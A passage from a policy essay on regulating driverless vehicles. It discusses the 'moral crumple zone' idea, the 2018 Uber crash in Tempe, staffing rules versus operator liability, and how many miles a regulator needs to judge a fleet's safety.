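A law that requires a person to be available also provides someone to blame when the automated system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argues, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having little control, which protects the system and the company behind it.

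In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety management. Some months before the crash, the company had cut its test-car crews from two people to one. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because the driver had real control and would probably have had time to prevent the crash if she had been paying attention. But Uber had left her alone in a job where attention predictably fades.

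Germany's technical supervisor faces the same risk. The law gives a named person real powers, but the employer decides how many vehicles that person handles and how long each decision may take. In California, the police send notices of traffic violations to the manufacturer, so responsibility stays with the company that sets the staffing. To judge an individual's blame fairly, a court would need to know what the person could see, how much time they had and how many other cases were waiting. An operator's logs can record all of this, and a law that requires a person to be available could also require those records.

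### Liability instead of staffing rules

The strongest objection to staffing rules is that they can cause more harm than they prevent. In an invented example, human drivers cause one serious injury per million miles and robotaxis cause 0.2, so robotaxis cause 20 injuries over 100 million miles. A rule that requires more staff cuts the robotaxis' injury rate by a tenth, but it also raises fares, and passengers go back to human drivers for 20 million of the miles. The total rises to about 34 injuries. The rule causes more injuries than it prevents if more than 2.4% of the miles shift to human drivers, assuming that passengers who leave robotaxis travel by car and not by bus.

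The alternative is to hold operators responsible for results and let them choose how to achieve those results. This raises s, the operator's share of the loss, in the decision rule from the first section. The operator can then buy better sensors if they prevent more harm than another assistant would.

California uses this approach alongside its response times. A manufacturer must prove that it can pay for injuries and damage its vehicles cause. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but that keeping count of violations may be enough if the count leads to consequences.

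The DMV can shrink a company's fleet, restrict where and when it drives, or order a person back into the vehicle. It lifts the restriction once the company has shown with data that it has fixed the problem. A company can therefore operate without a person on board only as long as its results justify it. This should be a stronger incentive than a small fine, as Waymo's loss of access to California's freeways suggests.

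But results take time to measure. To be 95% confident that a fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a regulator would need about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would cover that distance in about 75 weeks, while a newcomer driving 40,000 miles a week would need more than 140 years. Staffing rules thus make most sense for new operators without a record, although they are also most expensive for small fleets.

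Liability also works poorly for harm that is hard to trace. California's proof of ability to pay covers collisions, but a stationary car can delay an ambulance without a collision, and the patient's family would have to show that the delay caused the harm. A city could instead charge the operator for each minute that a car obstructs an emergency crew. At a hypothetical rate of $1,000 a minute, the 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would have cost Waymo $40,000. The company could then decide for itself whether to hire assistants, improve its software or take cars off the road sooner.
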